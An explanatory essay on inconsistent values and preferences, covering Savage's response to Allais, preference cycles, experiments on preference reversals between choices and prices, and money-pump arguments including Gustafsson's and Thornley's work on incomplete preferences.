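# Inconsistent values: why a conflict shows that something is wrong but not which value to change

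## The argument from inconsistency and the terms it uses

A person's values are inconsistent when their preferences or moral commitments cannot all be satisfied, or cannot all be correct, in any possible situation. Economists find inconsistency in choices between goods and gambles, and moral philosophers find it in principles that seem sound individually but conflict when combined. It interests both groups because it seems to let them criticize what a person wants without appealing to anything outside that person.

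People usually judge a choice by what the chooser cares about. A demanding, well-paid job, for example, is a mistake for someone who wanted free time above all. But if a person's values are the standard for judging everything else, it is hard to see what could make the values themselves wrong. Moral realists, who hold that moral truths exist whatever anyone thinks of them, can reply that values can miss the truth in the way that beliefs can. Anti-realists deny that there are such truths, so they cannot give this reply. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on why an anti-realist should bother with systematic ethics, likens their position to drawing a map with no territory. No map can be inaccurate if the true map is whichever one the mapmaker ends up drawing.

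### The argument in four premises

One answer places the standard inside the person. It has four premises, in which "values" covers preferences and commitments as well:

1. These values cannot all be satisfied, or cannot all be correct.
2. The person accepts that they should be.
3. So at least one of them fails by the person's own standard.
4. Nothing in this says which one.

Premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2. Premise 4 applies elementary logic. If we know only that P, Q and R are not all true, we can infer that at least one of them is false, but not which one.

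The wording "satisfied or correct" allows for two views of what a preference is, which Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) compare in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. On one view, a preference is a person's judgement that something would be better for them, which can be true or false, and on the other it is a relative desire, which cannot. The argument can start from either view, because contradictory judgements cannot all be true and sometimes no outcome can satisfy all of a person's desires.

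Dietrich and his co-authors illustrate "the person's own standard" with someone who adds 11,866 to 14,977 and gets 26,853 instead of 26,843. The adder has broken rules that the adder accepts, so we need no outside authority to call the answer wrong. Anyone can find the mistake by checking the sum column by column, but according to premise 4, there is no such check for a conflict among values.

### Savage's remark

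The best-known statement of the idea that preferences can be mistaken comes from the statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. Savage presented his theory of rational choice at a symposium in Paris in May 1952, and over lunch the economist Maurice Allais gave him two choices between gambles. In Savage's retelling, the first choice was between $500,000 for certain (Gamble 1) and a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing (Gamble 2). The second choice was between an 11% chance of $500,000 (Gamble 3) and a 10% chance of $2,500,000 (Gamble 4), with nothing otherwise. Savage preferred Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, a combination that his own theory ruled out.

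Savage then pictured the gambles as a lottery with a hundred tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes ($500,000 in the first choice, nothing in the second), so they give no reason to prefer either gamble. On tickets 1 to 11, both choices are between $500,000 for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. Savage found that he would take the certain sum, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

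He wrote that he had corrected an error by making the switch. He granted that in one sense "preferences, being entirely subjective, cannot be in error", but said that "in a different, more subtle sense they can be". He explained this second sense only with an example. A new car costs $2,134.56, or $2,228.41 with a radio, and the buyer is inclined to add the radio because the extra cost looks small next to the price of the car. He then asks himself whether he would pay $93.85 for a radio if the car were already his. He is sure that he would not, and concludes that his first inclination was an error.

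In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), the economists Nielsen and Rehbeck use the remark as their epigraph and define the subtle sense. They count breaking a rule of choice as a mistake if the person would not stand by it after fully understanding what the rule and the choices imply. A person who understands these implications and still stands by the choice has not made a mistake in this sense, even if the choice looks odd to others.

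Savage was confident about which preference to blame, but his justification is less clear. Dietrich and colleagues point out that he treats one particular preference as the "error" in each of his cases (for Gamble 4, for the radio) and never explains what makes one way of looking at the matter erroneous and the other correct. The car buyer could also have become consistent by deciding that a radio is worth $93.85 after all. Savage could have kept his preference for Gamble 4 and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, which his theory equally permits. He also recognised that anyone who keeps both original preferences after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle that they violate.

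### Preferences, commitments and cycles

A preference is an attitude of wanting one option more than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank one thing against another, whereas "good" rates a single thing. They are subjective because they belong to a particular agent, whereas "better" may be meant to hold for everyone. A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and uses to judge options. A commitment is a principle or judgement that a person accepts and means to live by.

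Commitments can be inconsistent even when they don't involve ranking options. Carlsmith lists three claims that many people find plausible: that it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally significant difference between the two cases. Anyone who accepts two of these claims has to reject the third.

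The argument about preferences relies mainly on three formal notions. A ≻ B means that the person prefers A to B, and A ∼ B means that the person is indifferent between A and B.

- Completeness: for any two options A and B, either A ≻ B, or B ≻ A, or A ∼ B.
- Transitivity: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C.
- Cycle: A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A.

A cycle violates transitivity because A ≻ B and B ≻ C require A ≻ C, but the person has C ≻ A. In milder cases, transitivity fails without a cycle. For example, a thousand cups of coffee might each contain one more grain of sugar than the last, starting with an unsweetened cup. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between neighbouring cups but clearly prefers the unsweetened cup to the sweetest one, so her indifference is not transitive.

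Preferences are incomplete when a person has no ranking of two options. For example, someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, and this need not be indifference. Savage suggested testing for indifference by adding a tiny bonus to one of the options. An indifferent person will presumably take the option with the bonus, while someone who has no ranking may go on hesitating. Some gaps close in exactly one way once the person learns or reflects more, some could close in several ways, and some may never close. A gap is not an inconsistency, because none of the person's preferences conflict. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, and has no view yet about A and C, can satisfy transitivity by adding a preference, whereas someone whose preferences form a cycle has to give one up.

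### Three jobs

Suppose a person is comparing three job offers, A, B and C, on three criteria that reflect her values: the security that pay brings, free time, and meaningful work.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | A | B | C |
| Free time | B | C | A |
| Meaning | C | A | B |

She gives the three criteria equal weight and prefers whichever of two jobs is better on at least two of them. Job A beats job B on pay and meaning, so A ≻ B. Job B beats job C on pay and free time, so B ≻ C. Job C beats job A on free time and meaning, so C ≻ A. Her preferences form a cycle, so if all three offers are open at once, she prefers another job to whichever one she accepts.

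Each criterion in the table ranks the jobs transitively on its own, and she could give a friend a reason for each comparison of two jobs. The cycle appears only when she puts the three comparisons together.

Cycles can also arise without this rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The agent prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, the boxes seem equal on the other two colors. Like the coffee-cup example but unlike the job example, this cycle needs some near-ties: the red ball in box 1 is more attractive than the one in box 2, while the one in box 3 seems equal to both. The worry is not purely theoretical. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*,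 the mathematician Kenneth May (1954) used experimental evidence to argue that utility theory, which requires transitivity, cannot reflect people's actual preferences in many economic situations, even approximately.

The job-seeker's cycle is a weaker kind of conflict than a contradiction. Someone who decides both to buy the suit and not to buy it has, as Carlsmith observes, no policy at all, because nobody can carry out both decisions. This is true whether or not the person cares about being consistent. The job-seeker does have a policy of sorts. Offered A and B she can take A, offered B and C she can take B, and offered C and A she can take C. But her preferences don't determine a choice when all three are offered. To call them inconsistent, and not merely unhelpful in that one situation, she or her critic has to appeal to transitivity. The argument therefore depends more on premise 2 for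 a cycle than for a contradiction.

### Change of mind, disagreement and ignorance

Several ordinary conditions resemble inconsistency but do not support premise 1. One is a change of mind, as when the job-seeker prefers A to B in the spring and B to A in the autumn. In the framework that Dietrich and colleagues take from the philosopher John Broome, requirements of rationality restrict which attitudes a person can hold at the same time, and she never had to hold both preferences at once. In practice, a change of mind can be hard to distinguish from an inconsistency. Savage reported that he still felt drawn to his original preferences after he had revised one of them.

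Disagreement between people can produce the same pattern as the table. If three voters each rank candidates A, B and C in the order that a different row gives for the jobs, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, a standard result about voting, and none of the voters is inconsistent. The group's lack of a stable ranking is a problem of collective choice, whereas the job-seeker has to hold all three majority preferences herself.

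Missing information can lead a sensible person to trade in a circle. Carlsmith imagines someone who pays to exchange a circus ticket for an opera ticket, learns that a favourite singer is ill, and pays again to get the circus ticket back. They end up with the ticket they started with and less money, but their preferences never conflicted. They preferred the opera with the singer to the circus, and the circus to the opera without the singer. The job-seeker's case differs because she already knows everything in the table. More facts about the jobs might change her rankings, but the lack of those facts did not cause her cycle.

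### Where the premises are open to dispute

It can be hard to tell whether premise 1 holds in a given case, especially in ethics. A person who cannot keep two promises on the same afternoon is in a painful position, but the promises need not be inconsistent, because the person could have kept both in luckier circumstances.

Premise 2 is the easiest to reject. Savage imagined a critic who makes no logical errors but still violates the theory's postulates, because following his own taste seems more sensible to him than following someone else's theory. Savage admitted that he could not really refute this critic. He could only report that he felt uncomfortable when he found he had preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, much as he did when he noticed a contradiction among his beliefs. Others do not feel this discomfort, or do not trust it. The political scientist Hannu Nurmi, in *Making sense of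 intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, holds that many of the departures from utility theory that experimenters have recorded make intuitive sense. The usual reply is the money pump, a series of trades that exploits a cycle of preferences to leave the agent with what it had at the start and less money. The dispute over premise 2 is largely about what the money pump proves.

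Preference reversals, in which people rank two options one way when choosing between them and the other way when pricing them, provide experimental evidence relevant to premises 3 and 4. They raise the question of whether the way a preference arose can show that it is the faulty one. Dietrich and colleagues note that if a person chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, an observer who credits her with consistent underlying preferences must treat at least one of the three choices as needing correction, but cannot tell which from the violation of transitivity alone. The same is true of the job-seeker, whose cycle would disappear if she reversed any one of her three preferences. Evidence about how she formed them, or a rule for deciding between them, might still identify one as faulty.

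## Preference reversals and the search for the faulty preference

Researchers have spent more than fifty years trying to explain preference reversals, mostly by comparing people's choices between bets with the prices they put on them. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, a review of this work, gives a pair that several experimenters used:

- P-bet: 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, and 1 chance in 36 of losing $1.
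- $-bet: 11 chances in 36 of winning $16, and 25 chances in 36 of losing $1.50.

(Braga prints 9 chances of winning the $16, but the chances have to add up to 36.) The P-bet offers a likely small win, and the $-bet offers an unlikely large one. On average they pay almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85.

Participants say which bet they would rather play. In a separate task, they see each bet by itself and state the lowest price at which they would sell it. Many people choose the P-bet but put a higher price on the $-bet. Suppose one participant asks $3 for the P-bet and $5 for the $-bet. If these prices are accurate, she is indifferent between the $-bet and $5, and between the P-bet and $3. She prefers $5 to $3, so transitivity requires her to prefer the $-bet to the P-bet, but she chose the P-bet. This pattern is called a standard reversal, and choosing the $-bet while putting a higher price on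 the P-bet is called a non-standard reversal.

Sellers often ask for more than they would accept, so many experimenters use a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in 1964. The participant states a price for a bet, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the price, she sells the bet for that offer, and otherwise she plays it. Her price has no effect on the offer. If she overstates it, she may miss an offer she would have liked to accept, and if she understates it, she may have to sell for less than the bet is worth to her.

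### The early experiments

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had noticed that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the probabilities, while their prices depended mostly on the amounts to win. They designed pairs of bets to pull the two apart, and in 1971 they published three experiments in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*. Braga gives the results as percentages of all choices:

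| Experiment | Standard reversals | Non-standard reversals | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary payoffs, selling prices | 42.5 | 3.1 | 54.4 |
| Imaginary payoffs, buying prices | 27.1 | 12.7 | 60.2 |
| Real payoffs, selling prices | 32.1 | 4.8 | 63.1 |

Most decisions were consistent, but the reversals went overwhelmingly in one direction. Carelessness should produce reversals in both directions in similar numbers. In 1973 Lichtenstein and Slovic replicated the finding in a Las Vegas casino, with gamblers betting their own money.

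Economists were reluctant to believe it. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They suspected that participants had too little at stake to think carefully, or that winnings during the session changed their attitude to risk. So they paid one group a flat $7, and for the other group they picked one task at random at the end and played it for real money. In the first group, 56% of P-bet choices conflicted with the participants' prices, compared with 70% in the second. These percentages cover only P-bet choices, so they are not comparable with those in the table. Grether and Plott also wondered whether the word "sell" triggered a habit of bargaining. When they asked instead for the exact amount that would leave the participant indifferent,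 the frequency of reversals hardly changed, and they conceded that the phenomenon remained.

When other economists raised the stakes or gave participants practice, reversals became somewhat less common but did not disappear. *Preference Reversals* (Alós-Ferrer, Granić, Kern and Wagner, 2016) reports that in most experiments, standard reversals occur at rates of 40% to 80% and non-standard ones at 5% to 30%.

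### A sure sum between the two prices

A reversal has at least two possible explanations. The person's preferences may form a cycle, in which case her choice and her prices can all be accurate. Or her prices may not match the preferences she shows when she chooses. One choice and two prices are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

In *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman added a third option, a sure sum of money fixed in advance. Suppose the sum is $3.50 and the woman prices the P-bet at $3 and the $-bet at $5. Her prices imply that she would take the $-bet over $3.50, and $3.50 over the P-bet. The experimenters then offer her both choices.

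If she chooses as her prices imply, her choices form a cycle: the P-bet over the $-bet, the $-bet over $3.50, and $3.50 over the P-bet. The experimenters then attribute her reversal to intransitivity. If she takes $3.50 over the $-bet, which she priced at $5, they classify the $-bet as overpriced. If she takes the P-bet, which she priced at $3, over $3.50, they classify the P-bet as underpriced. She may do both.

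In their study of bets, Tversky and colleagues attributed nearly two-thirds of the reversals to overpricing of the $-bet and no more than 10% to intransitivity. The rest involved underpricing of the P-bet. They then ran a similar study with payments at different dates. Participants might choose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, and then state the smallest immediate payment for which they would exchange each one. Here the standard reversal is to choose the sooner payment and put a higher cash value on the later one. The diagnosis came out much the same:

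| Later payment or sure sum? | Sooner payment or sure sum? | Diagnosis | Cases (of 104) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later payment | Sure sum | Intransitive choices | 16 (15%) |
| Sure sum | Sure sum | Later payment overpriced | 57 (55%) |
| Later payment | Sooner payment | Sooner payment underpriced | 12 (12%) |
| Sure sum | Sooner payment | Both of these pricing errors | 19 (18%) |

Their explanation is that people give payoffs more weight in pricing than in choosing, because a price is itself an amount of money. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already suggested how this might happen. Someone pricing the $-bet starts from the $16 prize and adjusts downwards for the risk, but stops too soon. Someone pricing the P-bet starts from $4 and needs to make only a small adjustment. The experiments of Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors fit this account, since standard reversals became rare when participants ranked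 bets instead of pricing them one by one.

### Repeating the questions

Tversky and colleagues asked each question once, but people often give different answers when they face the same choice again. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, examine whether this randomness could fully explain preference reversals.

Randomness can produce more preference cycles in one direction than the other even when nobody's underlying preferences are intransitive. Suppose 100 people value the P-bet and the $-bet at the same sure sum, and each chooses the P-bet over the $-bet half the time. When offered a somewhat larger sum, they still choose the $-bet over it 27% of the time, but the P-bet only 7% of the time, because their choices involving the P-bet vary less. The probability that one of them chooses the P-bet over the $-bet, the $-bet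 over the sum and the sum over the P-bet is 0.5 × 0.27 × 0.93, or about 0.126. The probability of the opposite cycle is 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or about 0.026. On average, about 13 of the 100 people would show the first cycle, which is the standard one, and about three would show the opposite.

To get past this problem, Loomes and Pogrebna tested a weaker requirement, weak stochastic transitivity, which says that if a person chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, she should choose X over Z at least half the time. In their main experiment, 184 people faced a P-bet with an 80% chance of £12 and a $-bet with a 25% chance of £50. They chose between the two bets eight times, and four times between each bet and each of a range of sure sums. From these choices the researchers estimated the sum that each person would choose over each bet half the time, and used it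 as the bet's inferred value. Participants also stated a value for each bet directly, four times, with a slider.

Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, adapted this design to delayed payments. They asked participants about £1,600 in 18 months and £2,500 in five years, and analysed 102 people's answers. The table compares each person's more frequent choice with the two kinds of value.

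| Study | Source of the values | Standard reversals | Non-standard reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loomes and Pogrebna, bets (184 people) | Inferred from choices | 12 | 1 |
| | Stated | 117 | 1 |
| Li and Loomes, delayed payments (102 people) | Inferred from choices | 38 | 2 |
| | Stated | 47 | 1 |

Loomes and Pogrebna agree with the 1990 study that reversals over bets arise mainly because people value bets differently when pricing them than when choosing between them. If random choice were the main explanation, taking the median of each person's stated values should have removed most of the reversals, but 117 remained. Intransitivity is not the main explanation either, since few people showed a reversal when both rankings came from their choices. Loomes and Pogrebna disagree with the 1990 study about the P-bet. On average, its stated value was slightly higher than the value inferred from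 choices (£8.87 against £8.18), so people did not underprice it relative to their choices. The gap for the $-bet was far larger, £18.32 against £6.55.

When Li and Loomes inferred the values of delayed payments from choices, most of the reversals remained, so intransitivity played a much larger part than the 15% attributed to it in the earlier diagnosis. The imbalance was still 29 to 1 when they ignored all differences of £25 or less.

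They also explain how the 1990 method could have missed this. Tversky and colleagues could diagnose a reversal only if the sum they had fixed fell between the two stated prices, which it did for only 104 of the 296 reversals in their study of delayed payments. The method also has no category for a person who overprices both options. Suppose someone usually chooses the sooner payment over the later one, but her choices against cash put the later payment at £925 and the sooner one at £875. Her choices would form a cycle if the cash on offer were £900. But she states prices of £1,250 for the later payment and £1,150 for the sooner one. If she is offered a sum between those prices, such as £1,200, she takes the cash over either payment, and the method classifies her as having overpriced the later payment.

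Li and Loomes used a single pair of payments, and the money was hypothetical. Their result makes it doubtful that a single cause explains reversals in general, but it does not overturn the diagnosis for bets, which Loomes and Pogrebna had broadly confirmed.

### Why "overpriced" does not mean "mistaken"

For the argument from inconsistency, the cause of a reversal matters only if it shows which response fails by the person's own standard. "Overpriced" sounds like exactly this kind of verdict. But consider again the woman who prices the P-bet at $3 and the $-bet at $5, and suppose that she takes $3.50 over either bet. Her choices and her prices give two rankings:

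- Choices: $3.50 ≻ P-bet ≻ $-bet.
- Prices: $-bet ≻ $3.50 ≻ P-bet.

Both rankings are transitive, and they differ only in where they place the $-bet. Tversky and colleagues call her price for the $-bet too high because they measure it against her choices. Someone who measured her choices against her prices could use the same answers to say that she is too reluctant to choose the $-bet. She could repair the inconsistency by lowering her price or by changing her choices.

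Loomes and Pogrebna recognise this and describe themselves as "agnostic on the question of what constitutes 'true' preference". They use "overvalued" only to mean that a stated value is higher than the one inferred from choices. They take choices as their reference point because most formal theories of decision start from comparisons between two options. This convention is reasonable for a theorist, but it gives the woman no reason to distrust her price.

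Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors make the same assumption explicit in their model. Each bet has a "true" utility, u(P) or u($), and people always choose the bet with the higher utility. The price of the P-bet is u(P) plus random noise, and the price of the $-bet is u($) plus noise with a positive average K. The noise explains why reversals occur, and K explains why most of them are standard. But we could instead assume that prices match the true utilities, apart from some noise, and that people choose as if the P-bet had a bonus B. Standard reversals would again outnumber the others, but the error would now be in the choices. The prominence hypothesis, which the psychologist Tversky and two co-authors proposed in 1988, also attributes the bias to choice rather than pricing.

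A detailed explanation of how people arrive at their prices also doesn't show which preference is faulty. People may focus on the prize when they price a bet and on the chance of winning when they choose between bets. We could know this and still not know how much attention each feature deserves.

A bet's average payout does not show which response is faulty, because people can reasonably value a bet below or above that average depending on whether they are cautious or enjoy risk. Even if the average payout were the right standard, it would hardly favour either response in the experiment of Loomes and Pogrebna. The $-bet there pays £12.50 on average. The mean stated value was £5.82 above this, and the mean value inferred from choices was £5.95 below it.

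The case for trusting choices looks even weaker with delayed payments. For each payment, Li and Loomes calculate the annual rate of return that would turn its average cash value into the full amount by the due date. Stated values imply rates of 18.2% for the sooner payment and 10.8% for the later one, while choices imply 49.1% and 22.9%. The rates from stated values are closer to those in ordinary economic life. Li and Loomes therefore suggest, without settling the question, that people may be undervaluing both payments when they choose rather than overvaluing them when they state a price.

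If intransitive preferences cause the reversal, the person may not have misreported any of them. In regret theory, people care about how an outcome compares with what they would have got from the other option, and they give large differences extra weight. Such a person can accurately report that she prefers the $-bet to a sure sum, the sum to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet. After the diagnosis, she still has a cycle like the job-seeker's.

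The way a preference arose can still count against it if the person rejects the influence. Suppose she learns that the £50 prize pulled up her price, and she replies that she never meant the size of the prize to count for so much. Her price then fails by a standard she accepts, which is close to what Nielsen and Rehbeck mean by a mistake. But the price fails only because she rejects the influence, and she might equally reject her attraction to near-certain wins. Some experimenters have looked for such judgements by showing people their inconsistencies and letting them revise them. Others have used trades in which reversals cost people money.

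In policy work, the purpose of a survey can sometimes settle which response to use. Governments often rely on surveys of what people would pay for cleaner air or safer roads. If an official wants to know which project citizens would pick, and the amounts they say they would pay predict this badly, then those amounts are unsuitable for that purpose, though they could still express what the citizens care about.

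### Preferences made during the question

So far we have assumed that the person has a preference between the two bets before anyone asks. Lichtenstein and Slovic doubted this. They thought that the preferences people reveal depend on how they process the information, which depends on whether they have to choose a bet or name a price. Psychologists call such preferences constructed. If neither response reports an earlier preference, neither can misreport one, and there is no true preference behind the answers to find.

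People's uncertainty about their own answers fits this view. Li and Loomes asked participants whether each choice was definite or only probable, and participants marked 57% of the direct choices between the two payments as probable. When the same people chose repeatedly between one of the payments and various amounts of cash, fewer than one in five always gave the same answer to the same question. Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors found that people take longer over choices that are part of a reversal, as they generally do when two options seem nearly equal.

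But the responses are not arbitrary. Loomes and Pogrebna found that people became steadily less willing to take a bet as the sure sum rose. Of the 117 people with standard reversals in their main experiment, 102 chose the P-bet on all eight occasions. People who priced one $-bet higher than others did also tended to price another higher (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means an identical order). But the values people stated for a $-bet were only weakly related to the values inferred from their choices (0.17). People seem to have a different but stable way of answering each task.

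A moderate version of the view can fit both kinds of evidence. People want more money and better odds before anyone asks them anything, but they have no settled rate at which they would trade one for the other. Choosing and pricing lead them to adopt different rates. On this account, the woman with the $3 and $5 prices has incomplete preferences about the two bets, and her two answers complete them in different ways. She would need to decide how much chance of winning she would give up for a larger prize, rather than find out which answer was wrong. Her existing preferences would not fully determine that decision.

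The first premise of the argument is that the person's values cannot all be satisfied or correct. Whether a reversal supports this premise depends partly on what we count as a preference. Many participants have two conflicting preferences if a preference is a stable disposition to rank options in a certain way, but they may have none about these bets if it has to be an attitude that exists independently of the question being asked.

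The moderate view is harder to apply to the most extreme answers. In the main experiment of Loomes and Pogrebna, 85 of the 184 people typically valued the $-bet at more than £12, yet all eight times they chose the P-bet over it, which offered an 80% chance of £12. Since £12 for certain is plainly better than an 80% chance of £12, no rate of exchange between money and odds makes those answers consistent. These people have to change something if they want to be consistent, but they could either lower their price for the $-bet or choose it over the P-bet.

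## Money pumps and whether a cycle is a defect

Suppose the job-seeker has job A, and a recruiter who knows her preferences can arrange swaps. The recruiter offers her job C for job A, and then job B for job C. She accepts both offers because she prefers C to A and B to C. The recruiter then offers to swap job B for job A if she pays $50. She would rather pay $50 and have job A than keep job B, so she pays. She now has the job she started with and $50 less, and the recruiter can begin again.

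*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) traces money-pump stories to a 1955 example by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. In Gustafsson's retelling, a dean sells a new professor a series of contracts for $20 each, going from full professor at $5,000 to assistant professor at $6,000, then to associate professor at $5,500 and back to full professor. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes may only have meant that the professor would regret any choice of contract. The name "money pump" and the standard version, in which the person ends up paying for something they could have kept, both date from 1965.

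### What the argument assumes

Let A− stand for job A minus the $50 fee. To get from the recruiter's profit to a defect in the job-seeker's preferences, we need four assumptions:

- Separability: at each offer, she should choose by her preferences among the options still open to her.
- Margin: she prefers A− to B.
- No free losses: it is irrational to end up knowingly with A− when she could have kept A for nothing.
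- No luck: if some preferences would force a person into irrational conduct in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

Margin is hard to deny. Job A− is still more meaningful than job B, and it still pays more if the fee is smaller than the difference in pay. More generally, someone who prefers one thing to another should be willing to give up something, however little, to get it. This could fail for a person who cares only about things that come in indivisible units, but Gustafsson suggests that the exploiter could then impose a small chance of a loss instead of a certain one.

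The assumption about free losses requires her to prefer A to A−. Her rule of preferring whichever job is better on two criteria does not imply this, because A and A− differ only in money. We also have to assume that she prefers more money when everything else is the same. Gustafsson grants that a person without this preference could give money away without being irrational. But the fee can be in anything that person cares about.

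The usual objection to the fourth assumption is that nobody meets such recruiters. Carlsmith imagines people estimating how much they would really lose to money pumps, finding that it isn't much, and wondering whether they would gain more from practising public speaking. This makes the argument weak as practical advice, but Gustafsson does not offer it as that. He holds that whether a person is rational should not depend on whom she meets, so the rarity of money pumps is irrelevant. Someone who thinks preferences only have to work in the situations a person is likely to face will reject the fourth assumption, and so the argument.

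### Seeing the trades coming

The recruiter's scheme works on someone who treats each offer as if it were the last. If she does not know what is coming, she may lose money through ignorance, like the opera-goer who exchanged tickets twice, so Gustafsson requires that she know all the offers in advance. But then she can use backward induction, which means working out what she would do at the last offer and reasoning back from there. At the third offer, she would pay to exchange B for A−. Accepting B at the second offer would then leave her with A−, and she prefers C to A−, so she would refuse. She can therefore take C at the first offer and keep it, paying nothing.

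*Money-Pump Arguments* reorders the offers, putting the fee first, to exploit someone who reasons like this. The job-seeker again starts with job A, and the trading ends as soon as she accepts an offer.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pays $50 and keeps A | Second offer | Pays, because refusing would lead to B, and she prefers A− to B |
| Second | Gets B | Third offer | Takes B, because refusing would lead to C, and she prefers B to C |
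| Third | Gets C | Keeps A for nothing | Takes C, because she prefers C to A |

She reasons from the bottom row up and pays $50 at once, although she could have kept job A for free by refusing all three offers. If her preferences would still form a cycle after a penny was added to every option, the exploiter can extend the scheme until she pays more than $1,000,000.

A known weakness of backward induction is that it can require a person to trust her future judgement even at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally, when she would have reason to doubt it. This order of offers avoids the problem because every choice in the last column ends the trading. Suppose she could reach the third offer without having made an irrational choice. She would take C there, and if she knew this at the second offer, refusing B was irrational. So she cannot reach the third offer without an irrational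 choice, and similar reasoning shows that she cannot reach the second. The argument assumes only that she is rational, and trusts herself to be, as long as she has made no irrational choice.

One might object that paying the $50 is sensible, because she cannot make her later self refuse B and C and so cannot really keep A without paying. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is sensible given her preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because the cycle is the only reason she cannot rely on herself to keep A.

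### Keeping to a plan

She could instead decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then do so. Philosophers call this resolute choice. It conflicts with Separability, since she would refuse C at the third offer because of her earlier decision, even though she prefers C to A.

Gustafsson asks in reply how the plan is supposed to hold at the third offer. If she still prefers C and refuses it, she acts against her all-things-considered preference, which he regards as irrational. The plan was attractive at the start because it would save her the fee. At the third offer she no longer faces the fee, and her only alternative to A is a job she likes better.

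Perhaps adopting the plan changes her preferences, so that she now prefers A to C. She then avoids the fee by giving up the cycle, which is what she should do according to the argument. Or perhaps the plan makes her unable to accept C. In that case she has an option that was not among the original offers, binding herself, and we can imagine a situation in which doing so isn't worthwhile. Finally, she might care about keeping to her plans for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational too, because having made a decision gives her no reason to stick to it when her original reasons no longer apply.

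Gustafsson's point about changed preferences seems right, but his objection to acting against a preference is less secure. Carlsmith does not accept that it is irrational to keep a commitment that conflicts with a later preference. Gustafsson assumes that her preference between A and C settles what she should do at the third offer. That assumption applies Separability, which a defender of resolute choice denies. His reply does show that resolute choice would require her to refuse a job she prefers when refusing no longer saves her anything.

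Plans also help only against offers that a person can foresee. Carlsmith describes someone who chooses chocolate over vanilla and then, on learning that strawberry is available, pays to switch to vanilla. Unlike the opera-goer, this person has learned nothing about how good the options are.

### Incomplete preferences

Plans are more useful to a person whose preferences are incomplete. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) gives the example of someone who doesn't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, even if a dollar is added to or subtracted from either one. If she swaps the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus $1, she has lost a dollar for nothing. Her preferences permit both swaps but require neither, whereas the job-seeker's preferences favoured every trade she made.

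Thornley proposes preventing the loss with a policy of never choosing an option that you prefer less than one you have already turned down. The owner of the egg turned it down when she took the album, so she will not accept the egg minus $1. The policy never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance, and she can reason backwards. Suppose she has turned down X and must choose between Y and Z. The policy could force her to act against a preference only if she preferred Y to Z and it ruled out Y for being worse than X. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X. She would have foreseen that turning down X could only lead to something worse, so she would have taken X.

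Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump for incomplete preferences. The owner of the egg receives four offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If she refuses them all, she keeps the egg for nothing. Gustafsson adds a principle of precaution, under which it is irrational to pass up an option if going on could lead, by permissible choices, to something worse and could not lead to anything better. At the fourth offer she may accept or refuse, because she does not rank the egg against the album minus $1. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the album minus $1, which is worse than the album, and could not get her anything she prefers to the album, so precaution requires her to accept. This means that at the second offer she is choosing between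 the egg minus $2 and the album, and she may choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with the egg minus $2, so she should pay $1 immediately.

Thornley's policy would also stop this pump. She turned down the album at the third offer, so she would not take the album minus $1 at the fourth. Gustafsson objects that the album without the fee is no longer available by then, so taking the album minus $1 would not be irrational. This objection is weaker here than it was against the job-seeker, because the policy only settles choices that her preferences leave open, and she has to settle them somehow. If she is certain that she will follow the policy, paying $1 to protect herself from her own later choices seems pointless, although Gustafsson thinks that precaution applies even then.

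Thornley argues more broadly against a claim he finds in many writings on AI safety. The claim is that some theorems show an agent will be liable to accept avoidable losses unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). He argues that none of the theorems usually cited show this. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, states that we can represent an agent in this way if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness and transitivity. It does not mention losses or exploitation. Another, the complete class theorem, does concern avoidable losses, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

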